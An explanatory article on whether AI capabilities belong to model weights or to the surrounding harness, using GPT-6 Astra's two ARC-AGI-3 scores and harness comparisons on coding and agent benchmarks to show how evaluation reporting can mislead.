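# Do AI capabilities belong to the model or to the system? Regulation and evaluation reporting

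## What a model, a system and a capability are

An AI model is a trained neural network. Its architecture specifies a series of arithmetic operations, and training sets the weights, often many billions of numbers, that those operations use. A large language model takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for each token that might come next. It cannot open a file or run a program, and it retains no information between calls.

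An AI system is a model plus the components that make it usable: an interface, tools, memory and safeguards. Safeguards are the filters, monitors, refusals and access limits that developers put in or around a model to prevent misuse. Much of the difference between a model and a system comes from the harness (some writers say "scaffold"), the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and determines when to retry or stop. Anyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude uses a system, though most people call it by the model's name.

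Laws, companies' safety rules and test reports sometimes assign capabilities and duties to the model and sometimes to the system, and the EU's AI Act defines the two separately. The same weights can do well in one harness and badly in another, so if a tester reports that a model can break into a computer network, it matters whether the weights would succeed in any reasonable harness or only in one that the tester spent three months building. A government that wants to restrict the danger has to know whether it comes from the model or the system.

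### From weights to a working agent

An agent is a system in which the model's output triggers actions whose results return to the model as new input. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code to find out why a test in a project is failing and fix the problem.

Before the model runs, the harness assembles the context, the full text that the model will receive, from a system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, any earlier conversation and the programmer's request. The system prompt holds standing instructions on behaviour, tool use and formatting. In Claude Code, it always loads first and the user never sees it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session, shows it taking up 4,200 tokens of a 200,000-token context window, the most that the model can use in one call, including output.

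The model then produces text one token at a time, and a sampling procedure outside the weights picks each token from the model's scores. Here the text is a tool call to run the test suite, written as a structured line that names a tool and its arguments. The model only writes this line, and the harness carries it out. The harness checks whether the user permits the command, runs it and adds the resulting error message to the context, then sends the whole longer context back to the model. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes this cycle for Claude Code. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* divides the work in Codex the same way, with the model doing the reasoning at each step and the harness doing everything else.

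On the second pass, the context contains the error message, and the model outputs a call to open the file named in the message. On the third, it outputs an edit to that file, and on the fourth, a call to rerun the test. A single request can take dozens of passes, according to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026). The weights stay the same throughout, so whatever the agent appears to have learned about the project is text in the context.

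That text keeps growing, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that hundreds of tool calls in one turn could exhaust the context window, so the harness has to shorten it. Avala AI's *Agent loop*, which documents another agent, lists increasingly drastic measures for a context near its limit, from light compaction through a summary written by a language model to aggressive trimming. Text that is dropped has no effect on the next call. If the summary omits the line number of the error, the model won't have it unless another tool call retrieves it. Two harnesses that summarise differently therefore give the same weights different inputs.

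The loop ends when the model outputs a message with no tool call, such as a report that the test now passes, or when the harness stops it at a cost or token limit. A failure may come from a wrong diagnosis in the model's output, a careless summary, or a limit that was too tight, and all of these look the same in the table of results.

### What a score depends on

Benchmarks run tasks repeatedly and count successes. The score, B(M, H, b, t), depends on the model M, the harness H, the budget b (tokens, tool calls, time and number of attempts) and the set of tasks t, including the rule for marking them. Because sampling is random, B is best read as an expected success rate, and individual measurements vary around it. A headline such as "Model M scores 70% on benchmark t" gives the model and the tasks but usually omits the harness and the budget.

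Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, sort the same ingredients into the identity of the thing under test and its operational context. The identity covers its architecture, parameters and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. The context covers the access method, settings, tools and inference budget. M is part of the identity, while H and b are part of the context, which anyone would need to know to repeat the test properly.

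Could a large enough benchmark average the harness away? Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why it could not. Their starting point is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations and which treats an observed score as true ability plus random error. With enough questions the error cancels out. For AI models Jo and Wilson write instead

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

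where φᵢ is the observed score on question i, θᵢ the underlying ability and εᵢ the random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts: s comes from the phrasing of the question, r from settings such as the sampling temperature, and g from the context, including the system prompt. A thousand more questions in the same harness will reproduce the same g.

If anything, the formula makes ordinary practice look more reliable than it is. Because g depends only on the context, a given harness would raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, so a fixed-harness comparison (a test in which every model runs in the same harness) would rank models correctly whichever harness the tester chose. But suppose one model scores 40% in a plain harness and 70% in an elaborate one, while a second scores 50% and 60%. The second model wins only in the plain harness. No sum of a model term and a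 harness term can produce those four scores, and which model is better depends on the harness, H.

Evaluators know this, and many practise elicitation, which means trying to get a model's strongest performance through prompting, tools, harness design, a larger budget or fine-tuning. Most of these methods amount to searching over H and b with M fixed. Fine-tuning, however, changes the weights, so strictly it replaces M with another model.

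### What it is to have a capability

A model may have a capability that no run has yet brought out, because a capability concerns what would happen, while a score records only what happened in certain runs. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), define capability using ideas from the philosophy of human ability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings and so on) under which, across test questions for X, the model's output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at X.

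Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a very weak sense, since the word sounds odd when applied to a neural network. They include it because defining a capability simply as reliable success under some conditions would count coincidences. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's answer is right, but nobody would call that addition. Memorised test answers pose the same problem and matter more in practice.

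Harding and Sharadin test whether an output is an attempt by changing the question. If 23 is replaced with 24, the answer should change, but if the question is reworded with the same numbers, the answer should stay the same. The rigged prompt fails this test. An evaluator following this method discards every output that is not an attempt, repeats this under several sets of conditions, and credits the model with the capability if the remaining outputs are reliably right under at least one set. The conclusion is unreliable when few attempts remain. Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs in every case, so Harding and Sharadin allow evidence from inside the network.

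The account handles refusals well. Safety training typically makes a model far less likely to attempt a harmful task but barely changes how often it succeeds when it does try, so a model that refuses to write malicious code may still have the capability. Harding and Sharadin raise an extreme case that is awkward for the account, in which training is so thorough that no prompt produces an attempt. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of such a model, yet we would want to say that it had lost the ability. They suggest also requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of producing the necessary text.

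"Reliably" also needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a problem within a compute budget, and counts the problem as solvable only if that probability is above a threshold δ, which excludes lucky guesses. Where to set δ depends on the use. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts is useless for answering customers' letters. With the same success rate but a larger compute budget, an attacker who can check each result automatically and make fifty independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

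### Which conditions the analysis allows

The phrase "some set of background conditions" covers a lot. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its bare mathematical function, so even the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the sampling procedure count as conditions. Weights never run without some surrounding software. To compare models, they recommend giving each one the conditions that suit it best, because a uniform prompt may handicap one more than another. This is a reasonable way to compare competence, but the result then depends on how hard the evaluator worked on each model.

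It also makes "can" much easier to establish than "cannot". One harness in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require failure in every admissible harness, and testers try only a handful. Sampling error aside, their best score is therefore a lower bound on the best score the model could get in any admissible harness.

The analysis requires a model to try to do the task, but this does not exclude a harness that contains a calculator. Suppose a model cannot multiply long numbers but can pass them to the calculator correctly. Its tool call changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes, so it passes the test for an attempt, and the calculator returns the right answer. The requirement does exclude a prompt that contains the answer, because copying explains that output better.

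Harding and Sharadin also regard the boundary of a model as largely a convention, and propose that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. A sufficiently complex harness, one that chains many model calls together, then makes a new model, though they do not specify how complex it must be. Oddly, the proposal also implies that outside testers who can reach a commercial model's weights only through the developer's hidden prompt and filters would have to count the prompt and filters as part of the model, while the developer, who can switch them off, would not.

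*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), by contrast, defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured groups of test conditions. On that definition, strong performance with a single harness is little evidence of capability. Stability is the better standard for a buyer who wants dependable work, but someone worried about misuse has more reason to ask whether any workable harness exists, since an attacker needs only one.

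### Keys, doors and three different claims

Philosophers have debated a similar question about dispositions, which are properties, like fragility, defined by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A disposition is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing itself, and extrinsic if it depends partly on the thing's surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, such as a key's power to open a particular door. The key loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same.

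Park (2017) disagrees in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, partly because of the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even in a world that contained nothing else. Someone with that intuition could say that the key has a permanent power to open locks of a certain shape, and that the locksmith changed the door. Both descriptions apply to weights. They have a fixed power to turn given inputs into given scores, which every exact copy of the file shares. But "can fix the failing test" is more like "can open that door", because changing the harness can make it false without changing the weights.

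There is a further candidate for the thing that has the power. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines that he and a certain disc are such that, if they came together, he would have a sensation of yellow. One may credit the disposition to him, to the disc, or to the two-part system of Lewis and disc, and in straightforward cases he thinks it does not matter which. With AI it does, because people copy, sell and restrict weights and harnesses separately. Three claims need separating:

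- The weights can do X.
- The weights can do X given harness H.
- The whole made of the weights and H can do X.

Model weights never run by themselves, so a claim about the weights alone has to mean something like "with standard sampling, a plain prompt and no tools". Suppose that under those conditions a model reliably multiplies two-digit numbers but almost always fails on ten-digit ones. We can judge the weights by the final text the model produces, and the whole system by what reaches the user. Four simple harnesses are then enough to show that, in every pair of claims, one can be true while the other is false.

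| Harness H | Task X | The weights can do X | The weights can do X given H | The whole can do X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a calculator that the model can call | Multiply ten-digit numbers | False | True | True |
| Spots any multiplication, computes it, and throws the model's text away | Multiply ten-digit numbers | False | False | True |
| Blanks out every digit before the user sees the text | Multiply two-digit numbers | True | True | False |
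| Cuts the question off after the first number | Multiply two-digit numbers | True | False | False |

The harness that blanks out digits is a simplified version of a safeguard. Harding and Sharadin discuss a perfect content filter of this kind and conclude that it masks the model's ability, so the model keeps the ability in general but lacks it in that deployment. Anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the filter.

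Scores on agent tasks most directly test the claim about the whole system. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines interactive evaluation as judging system-level performance from the full record of actions, tool results and changes of state. A claim about the weights requires another experiment, such as swapping in a much weaker model. If B hardly changes, as would happen with the harness that throws the model's text away, the harness was producing the result. If B falls sharply, the original weights were contributing something that the weaker ones could not, though it may be only the skill of calling a calculator. To learn whether the weights can do the task alone, the tester has to take the calculator away.

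## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks and runs new models on them, published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI launched it in early September 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The weights and games were the same both times, so the results show how much a harness can add to a single model. News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score from the harness where Astra got 62.7%, which made the improvement between the two models look larger than it was.

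### The games and the scoring

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player sees a grid, chooses an action and sees how the grid changes. From this the player has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model cannot get far on facts it learned in training.

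People play with buttons and a keyboard, while a language model receives the grid as text and replies with the name of an action. One action also needs two coordinates, each from 0 to 63, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent*, a guide to the official software.

Scores measure efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the human baseline for each level as the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. A model that needs many more actions than that earns less credit, which discourages brute force, and harder levels count for more than tutorial levels. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 62.7% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

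ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, but official scores come from a separate "semi-private" set. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize sends this set to a model provider's servers only if the provider agrees not to retain the data. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% in March. By 24 July the record was 30.2%, set by an Anthropic model, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

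### What the Standard harness discards

ARC Prize at first tested every model in one simple harness, which it now calls the Standard harness, with the same system prompt and no custom software. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted the benchmark to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. Tests with Duke University supported this reasoning, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

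The harness also limits how much of its earlier text a model can use. Recent models write private reasoning before each visible reply. Suppose a model works out that a red block opens a door and that it needs six more moves to get the block there. Its visible reply might contain only the next action and a short note. The Standard harness keeps the action, the note and the resulting grid but discards the reasoning, so at the next move the model has to reconstruct its plan from the note. The alternative setting, retained reasoning, keeps the private text in the context so the model can continue from it.

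The second setting affects long games. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the Standard harness drops the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. Coordinates run from 0 to 63, which implies a grid of 4,096 cells, so about 42 grids would reach the limit at one character per cell. By its hundredth move, a model may no longer have access to the early experiments that showed what the controls do. Compaction, which coding agents also use, replaces the old messages with a summary, which may preserve a rule the model found on its third move.

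### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. The low score puzzled OpenAI's staff, because Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how they looked for the cause.

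OpenAI's staff started from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the strategies with the models' recorded reasoning to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI's staff saw similarly poor play from Sol, which spent a long time on each action and made little progress, but they traced much of its confusion to the harness. A record of bad reasoning is not enough to tell whether the model or the harness caused the failure, because the model might have reasoned differently if it could see its earlier thoughts.

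OpenAI therefore rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, which developers use to access its models, and turned on retained reasoning and compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels. OpenAI says the score rose and token use fell because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move, so it thought less before each action and kept to a coherent strategy for longer.

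The comparison is good evidence that the official harness lowered Sol's score, because the model and the games stayed the same and neither setting contains anything about ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and the headline comparison changes both settings at once, so the 25-point gain cannot be divided between them.

It is much weaker evidence about how Sol compares with other companies' models. The Decoder's headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is based on scores of 38.3% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's score comes from the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5's comes from the semi-private games in ARC Prize's harness. The difference in games is hard to correct for, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them, yet Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private games in the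 official harness.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. As The Decoder reports, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

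### ARC Prize's results for Astra

By September ARC Prize had a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the context-management features that a model's provider designed. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
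|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two well-known scores come from runs at different reasoning effort settings. When effort is the same, Astra scores higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, by 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low. Reasoning effort greatly affects Astra's score in the Standard harness but has little effect in the Provider Adapter. Astra's lowest Provider Adapter score, with reasoning set to none, is 34 points above its best Standard score.

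In the bottom row, where reasoning is off, the Provider Adapter still adds 61.5 points, even though there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Compaction, or something else in how the adapter handles the history, probably accounts for most of that gain. Oddly, Astra scores twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps with private reasoning off it does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and some of the difference may be chance, because its policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

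The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level. Across public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses. On these, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times faster. Within the adapter, runs with more reasoning also cost less in total, probably because a model that works out a game sooner needs fewer moves to finish it. All twelve runs cost more than $10,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy still caps a semi-private run at that amount. Enforcing the cap would have lowered the budget and might have changed the scores.

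How Astra compares with people also depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, quotes ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation doesn't name the harness, and the Standard scores wouldn't support the same statement.

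### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

The ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's launch announcement compares scores from different harnesses: 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's Responses API harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The older models' scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. The row omits a much higher score for Sol that OpenAI had published five weeks earlier, using the same two settings as Astra but on the public games.

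The comparison spread widely, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In that article, TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness. A later TNW article repeated the claim of human parity on the same basis. Other writers were more careful from the start. The blogger Simon Willison gave both of Astra's scores with their costs, and Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the Standard result on 3 September. An EconoTimes article was still explaining the difference between the two scores at the end of October.

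Smaller discrepancies added to the confusion. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, and OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists listed 98.6% where the published version had a higher figure, as TNW reports. ARC Prize's table suggests that the draft and published figures came from different effort settings, since Astra scored 98.6% in the Provider Adapter at max effort and 99.9% at high effort.

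Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% are directly comparable because both scores come from the Standard harness and the semi-private games. The improvement is still large, at about 55 points. Astra's 99.9% could be fairly compared with a semi-private score for Sol in the Provider Adapter, but the nearest available figure is Sol's 38.3%, which comes from OpenAI's version of the harness and the public games.

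How much of the 92-point jump from 7.8% to 99.9% is credited to the new model, and how much to the new harness, depends on which one the tester changes first. If the model changes first, it gets 55 points and the harness gets 37. If the harness changes first, Sol's result on the public games suggests that it gets about 25 points, which would leave about 67 for the model. The figures are rough because the games differ, but they illustrate the problem with adding a model's contribution to a harness's.

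### Which harness gives the fairer test

OpenAI argues that its settings match how it trains and deploys its models. During training, it keeps a model's private reasoning in the conversation and summarises the conversation when it gets too long, and ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. A harness that deletes the reasoning after every move therefore tests the model in conditions that it was not trained for and that users of those products will not meet. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Standard harness gives the model a handicap that they did not have, although ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for people and models.

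ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It expects a future artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, to succeed under those conditions. Note-taking of this kind is a real ability, and Astra was good at it. Astra invented a compact notation for the lengths of mechanisms, the positions of controls and the order of planned moves, and its notes were more precise than those of other models. Sol, which could also write notes, scored 7.8%.

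The 99.9% score is the better evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games. The Duke result is a reason for caution about harnesses that contain a strategy for a particular game, but retained reasoning and compaction don't contain one. The semi-private games were also meant to be new to the model. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a lower score in a more restrictive harness doesn't invalidate the higher one.

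A shared harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since each provider's adapter may have different features, but it can still favour one company's models. The Decoder describes a dispute after OpenAI's experiment over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older style of API that lacked features available in Anthropic's. The Standard harness has also changed over time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that, when testing an earlier Anthropic model, ARC Prize reworded the system prompt to invite models to carry information forward. A model that takes good notes only when asked would have scored differently before and after the change.

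Testing a model "as deployed" isn't a permanent standard either, because the deployment changes. In the launch announcement, OpenAI warns that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed, and introduces a Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context instead. OpenAI planned to make this feature the default for Astra within weeks, so a test that matched Codex in July would soon no longer match it.

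A near-perfect score is also limited evidence about new weights. Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW. If Nvidia designed it around these games, Chollet's rule would exclude it. If it didn't, an older model in a better harness could do about as well as Astra, and a buyer choosing between the two would learn more by comparing their costs or their results on harder tasks.

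ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code, where the model wrote its own maze solver and then added programs for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That reason doesn't fully apply to the Provider Adapter, since every human tester had a memory.

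### Whether hidden reasoning is part of the model

In OpenAI's version of the harness, the tester's software sends the ID of the previous response with each new move, and the API restores the earlier reasoning. ARC Prize cannot see this reasoning, so it calls it "opaque reasoning state". The reasoning may look like part of the model because the provider keeps it, the model uses it and no outsider can read it.

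On the definitions used so far, the stored reasoning is not part of the model. It is text in the context, and the software that stores and restores it is part of the harness, even though that software runs on the provider's servers. Harding and Sharadin would let whatever stays fixed across all evaluations count as part of the model, but the reasoning doesn't meet that criterion either, because it differs from game to game and ARC Prize tested Astra both with and without it.

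Still, retaining the reasoning adds very little to the harness. The model wrote the text, and keeping it takes no knowledge of the game. Within a single reply, a model can draw on the reasoning it has written. It loses that reasoning between moves only because each move is a separate call and the Standard harness doesn't send the text back. Anyone with Astra's weights could keep the text in the context with a little ordinary code. A calculator, by contrast, supplies answers that the weights may be unable to produce.

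Compaction is harder to classify, because choosing what to keep is part of playing well. If Astra writes the summaries, its weights still deserve most of the credit, but if a different model writes them, that model is helping to play the game. An outside tester who sees only the API cannot easily tell which is happening. ARC Prize can publish its own code and replays of every game, but not what happens on OpenAI's servers.

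TNW concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. The first half is right, but OpenAI's API customers buy access to a service that runs the weights, not the weights themselves. The two settings are documented features of that service, as TNW also points out, so the 99.9% score describes something these customers can use if they turn the settings on.

### Later scores and the change of policy

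ARC Prize has changed its policy since the dispute. It may now test a model in either harness or both, and it has committed to reporting the results separately and labeling each with its harness. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain the two harnesses.

Other models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table covering all three generations of the benchmark, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026. For November, it lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. With so many scores near 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes well between the leading models.

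The table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores in a single column without labeling the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% can only be a Provider Adapter score, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% is the Standard one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.44%, but a reader cannot tell from the table whether to compare that with Astra's 62.7%, which it beats, or with Astra's 99.9%, which is much higher.

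## How much the harness changes scores on coding and agent benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra got its lower ARC-AGI-3 score in a harness unlike most that people use for work. Until recently it was hard to tell whether harnesses matter as much on ordinary tasks, such as fixing bugs or researching a question online, because testers seldom ran several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness.

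Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, at a cost of about $40,000. On most benchmarks, HAL used a harness that earlier researchers had built for that kind of task. On three benchmarks, it also tried a "generalist" harness, which uses the same prompts and tools for every task.

### The same weights in different harnesses

One of those three is SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real bug reports and other issues from open-source Python projects, which the agent must resolve by changing the code. The specialised harness, SWE-Agent, gives the model a custom interface for editing code. In SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scored 46%. In the generalist harness, they scored 34% and 12%. HAL's results page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, also lists OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, with 54% in SWE-Agent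 and 6% in the generalist harness. Most of these scores come from a single run, so chance could easily move one by 7 points, but not by 34.

The specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research. It usually cost more to run.

Some differences between harnesses are malfunctions. Kapoor and colleagues inspected logs from three benchmarks and found that agents had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A harness can also raise scores unfairly. The harness supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had test questions among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

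On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the harness reversed the ranking of two Claude models. In CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialised harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2%, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told HAL's team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a harness that used Claude Code, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. HAL's page for that harness, *Claude Code*, lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8% and Opus 4.1 at 42.2%. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the team raised Opus 4.5's score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved.

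Gaps tend to be smaller when every harness in the comparison was built for the task. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that switching harnesses on the full SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists the newer Claude Opus 4.8 at 86.8% in Claude Code and 83.4% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

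On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a harness shared by all the models and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) takes these figures from a leaderboard published by Morph, a vendor, so they are weaker evidence than HAL's. The 9.5-point difference between the two harnesses is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the shared harness.

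### A controlled comparison on GAIA

These harnesses came from different teams with different budgets, so it is hard to say what caused the gaps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test and registered the predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 questions from its two easier levels, with five models, three harnesses and three attempts at each question.

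The simplest harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a single loop. Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress and can request revisions. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, the largest gap at 28 points, while GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the strongest model had the largest.

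The 28-point figure probably overstates the loop's own contribution. It leaves out many Claude runs in the two more structured harnesses that crashed because of an error in Anthropic's API. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out could also inflate Opus's scores in those harnesses if the crashes fell mostly on hard questions. The tools differed too, since ReAct had a web browser and the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor.

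The Claude Haiku 4.5 results are cleaner evidence because the two harnesses compared had identical tools. On the easier questions, the model scored 22.6% in planner-then-executor, clearly below its score in Planner-Actor-Rater, so the difference must come from how the harness organises the work.

Which model scores higher depends partly on how crashed runs are counted. If they are excluded, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beats Opus in ReAct by about 69% to 56%, and Opus beats Gemini in Planner-Actor-Rater by 84% to 75%. If they are counted as failures, Opus drops to about 70% in Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scores higher in both harnesses.

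### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice between models of roughly equal strength. If they are right, many of the gains people credit to new models come from harnesses.

They explain this with control theory. Because the harness controls what enters the context, they treat recovering from errors and retaining relevant information as properties of the harness. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but on their account it cannot compensate for a poor feedback loop.

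How much a model loses when the harness discards information depends partly on the model. ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness discarded the private reasoning of both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Astra did far better, apparently in part because it wrote better notes to itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim by running three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history in context and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised older steps, shortened the tool descriptions and retried after certain failures. The full one added self-checks, output validation and the ability to return to an earlier state.

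| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 5 points at most. In the logs, agents using the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work, which may explain the difference in scores between harnesses.

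Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses averaged 7.8 times the variance between models. They also find that two models swapped ranks between two harnesses in six of nine possible cases. Some of these swaps may be due to chance. GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness by half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

### Working out the shares by hand

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If every model runs in every harness, the variance of all the scores splits exactly into three parts:

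Var(B) = model variance + harness variance + interaction

The model variance is the variance of the models' average scores across harnesses, and the harness variance is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which measures how much better some harnesses suit some models than others.

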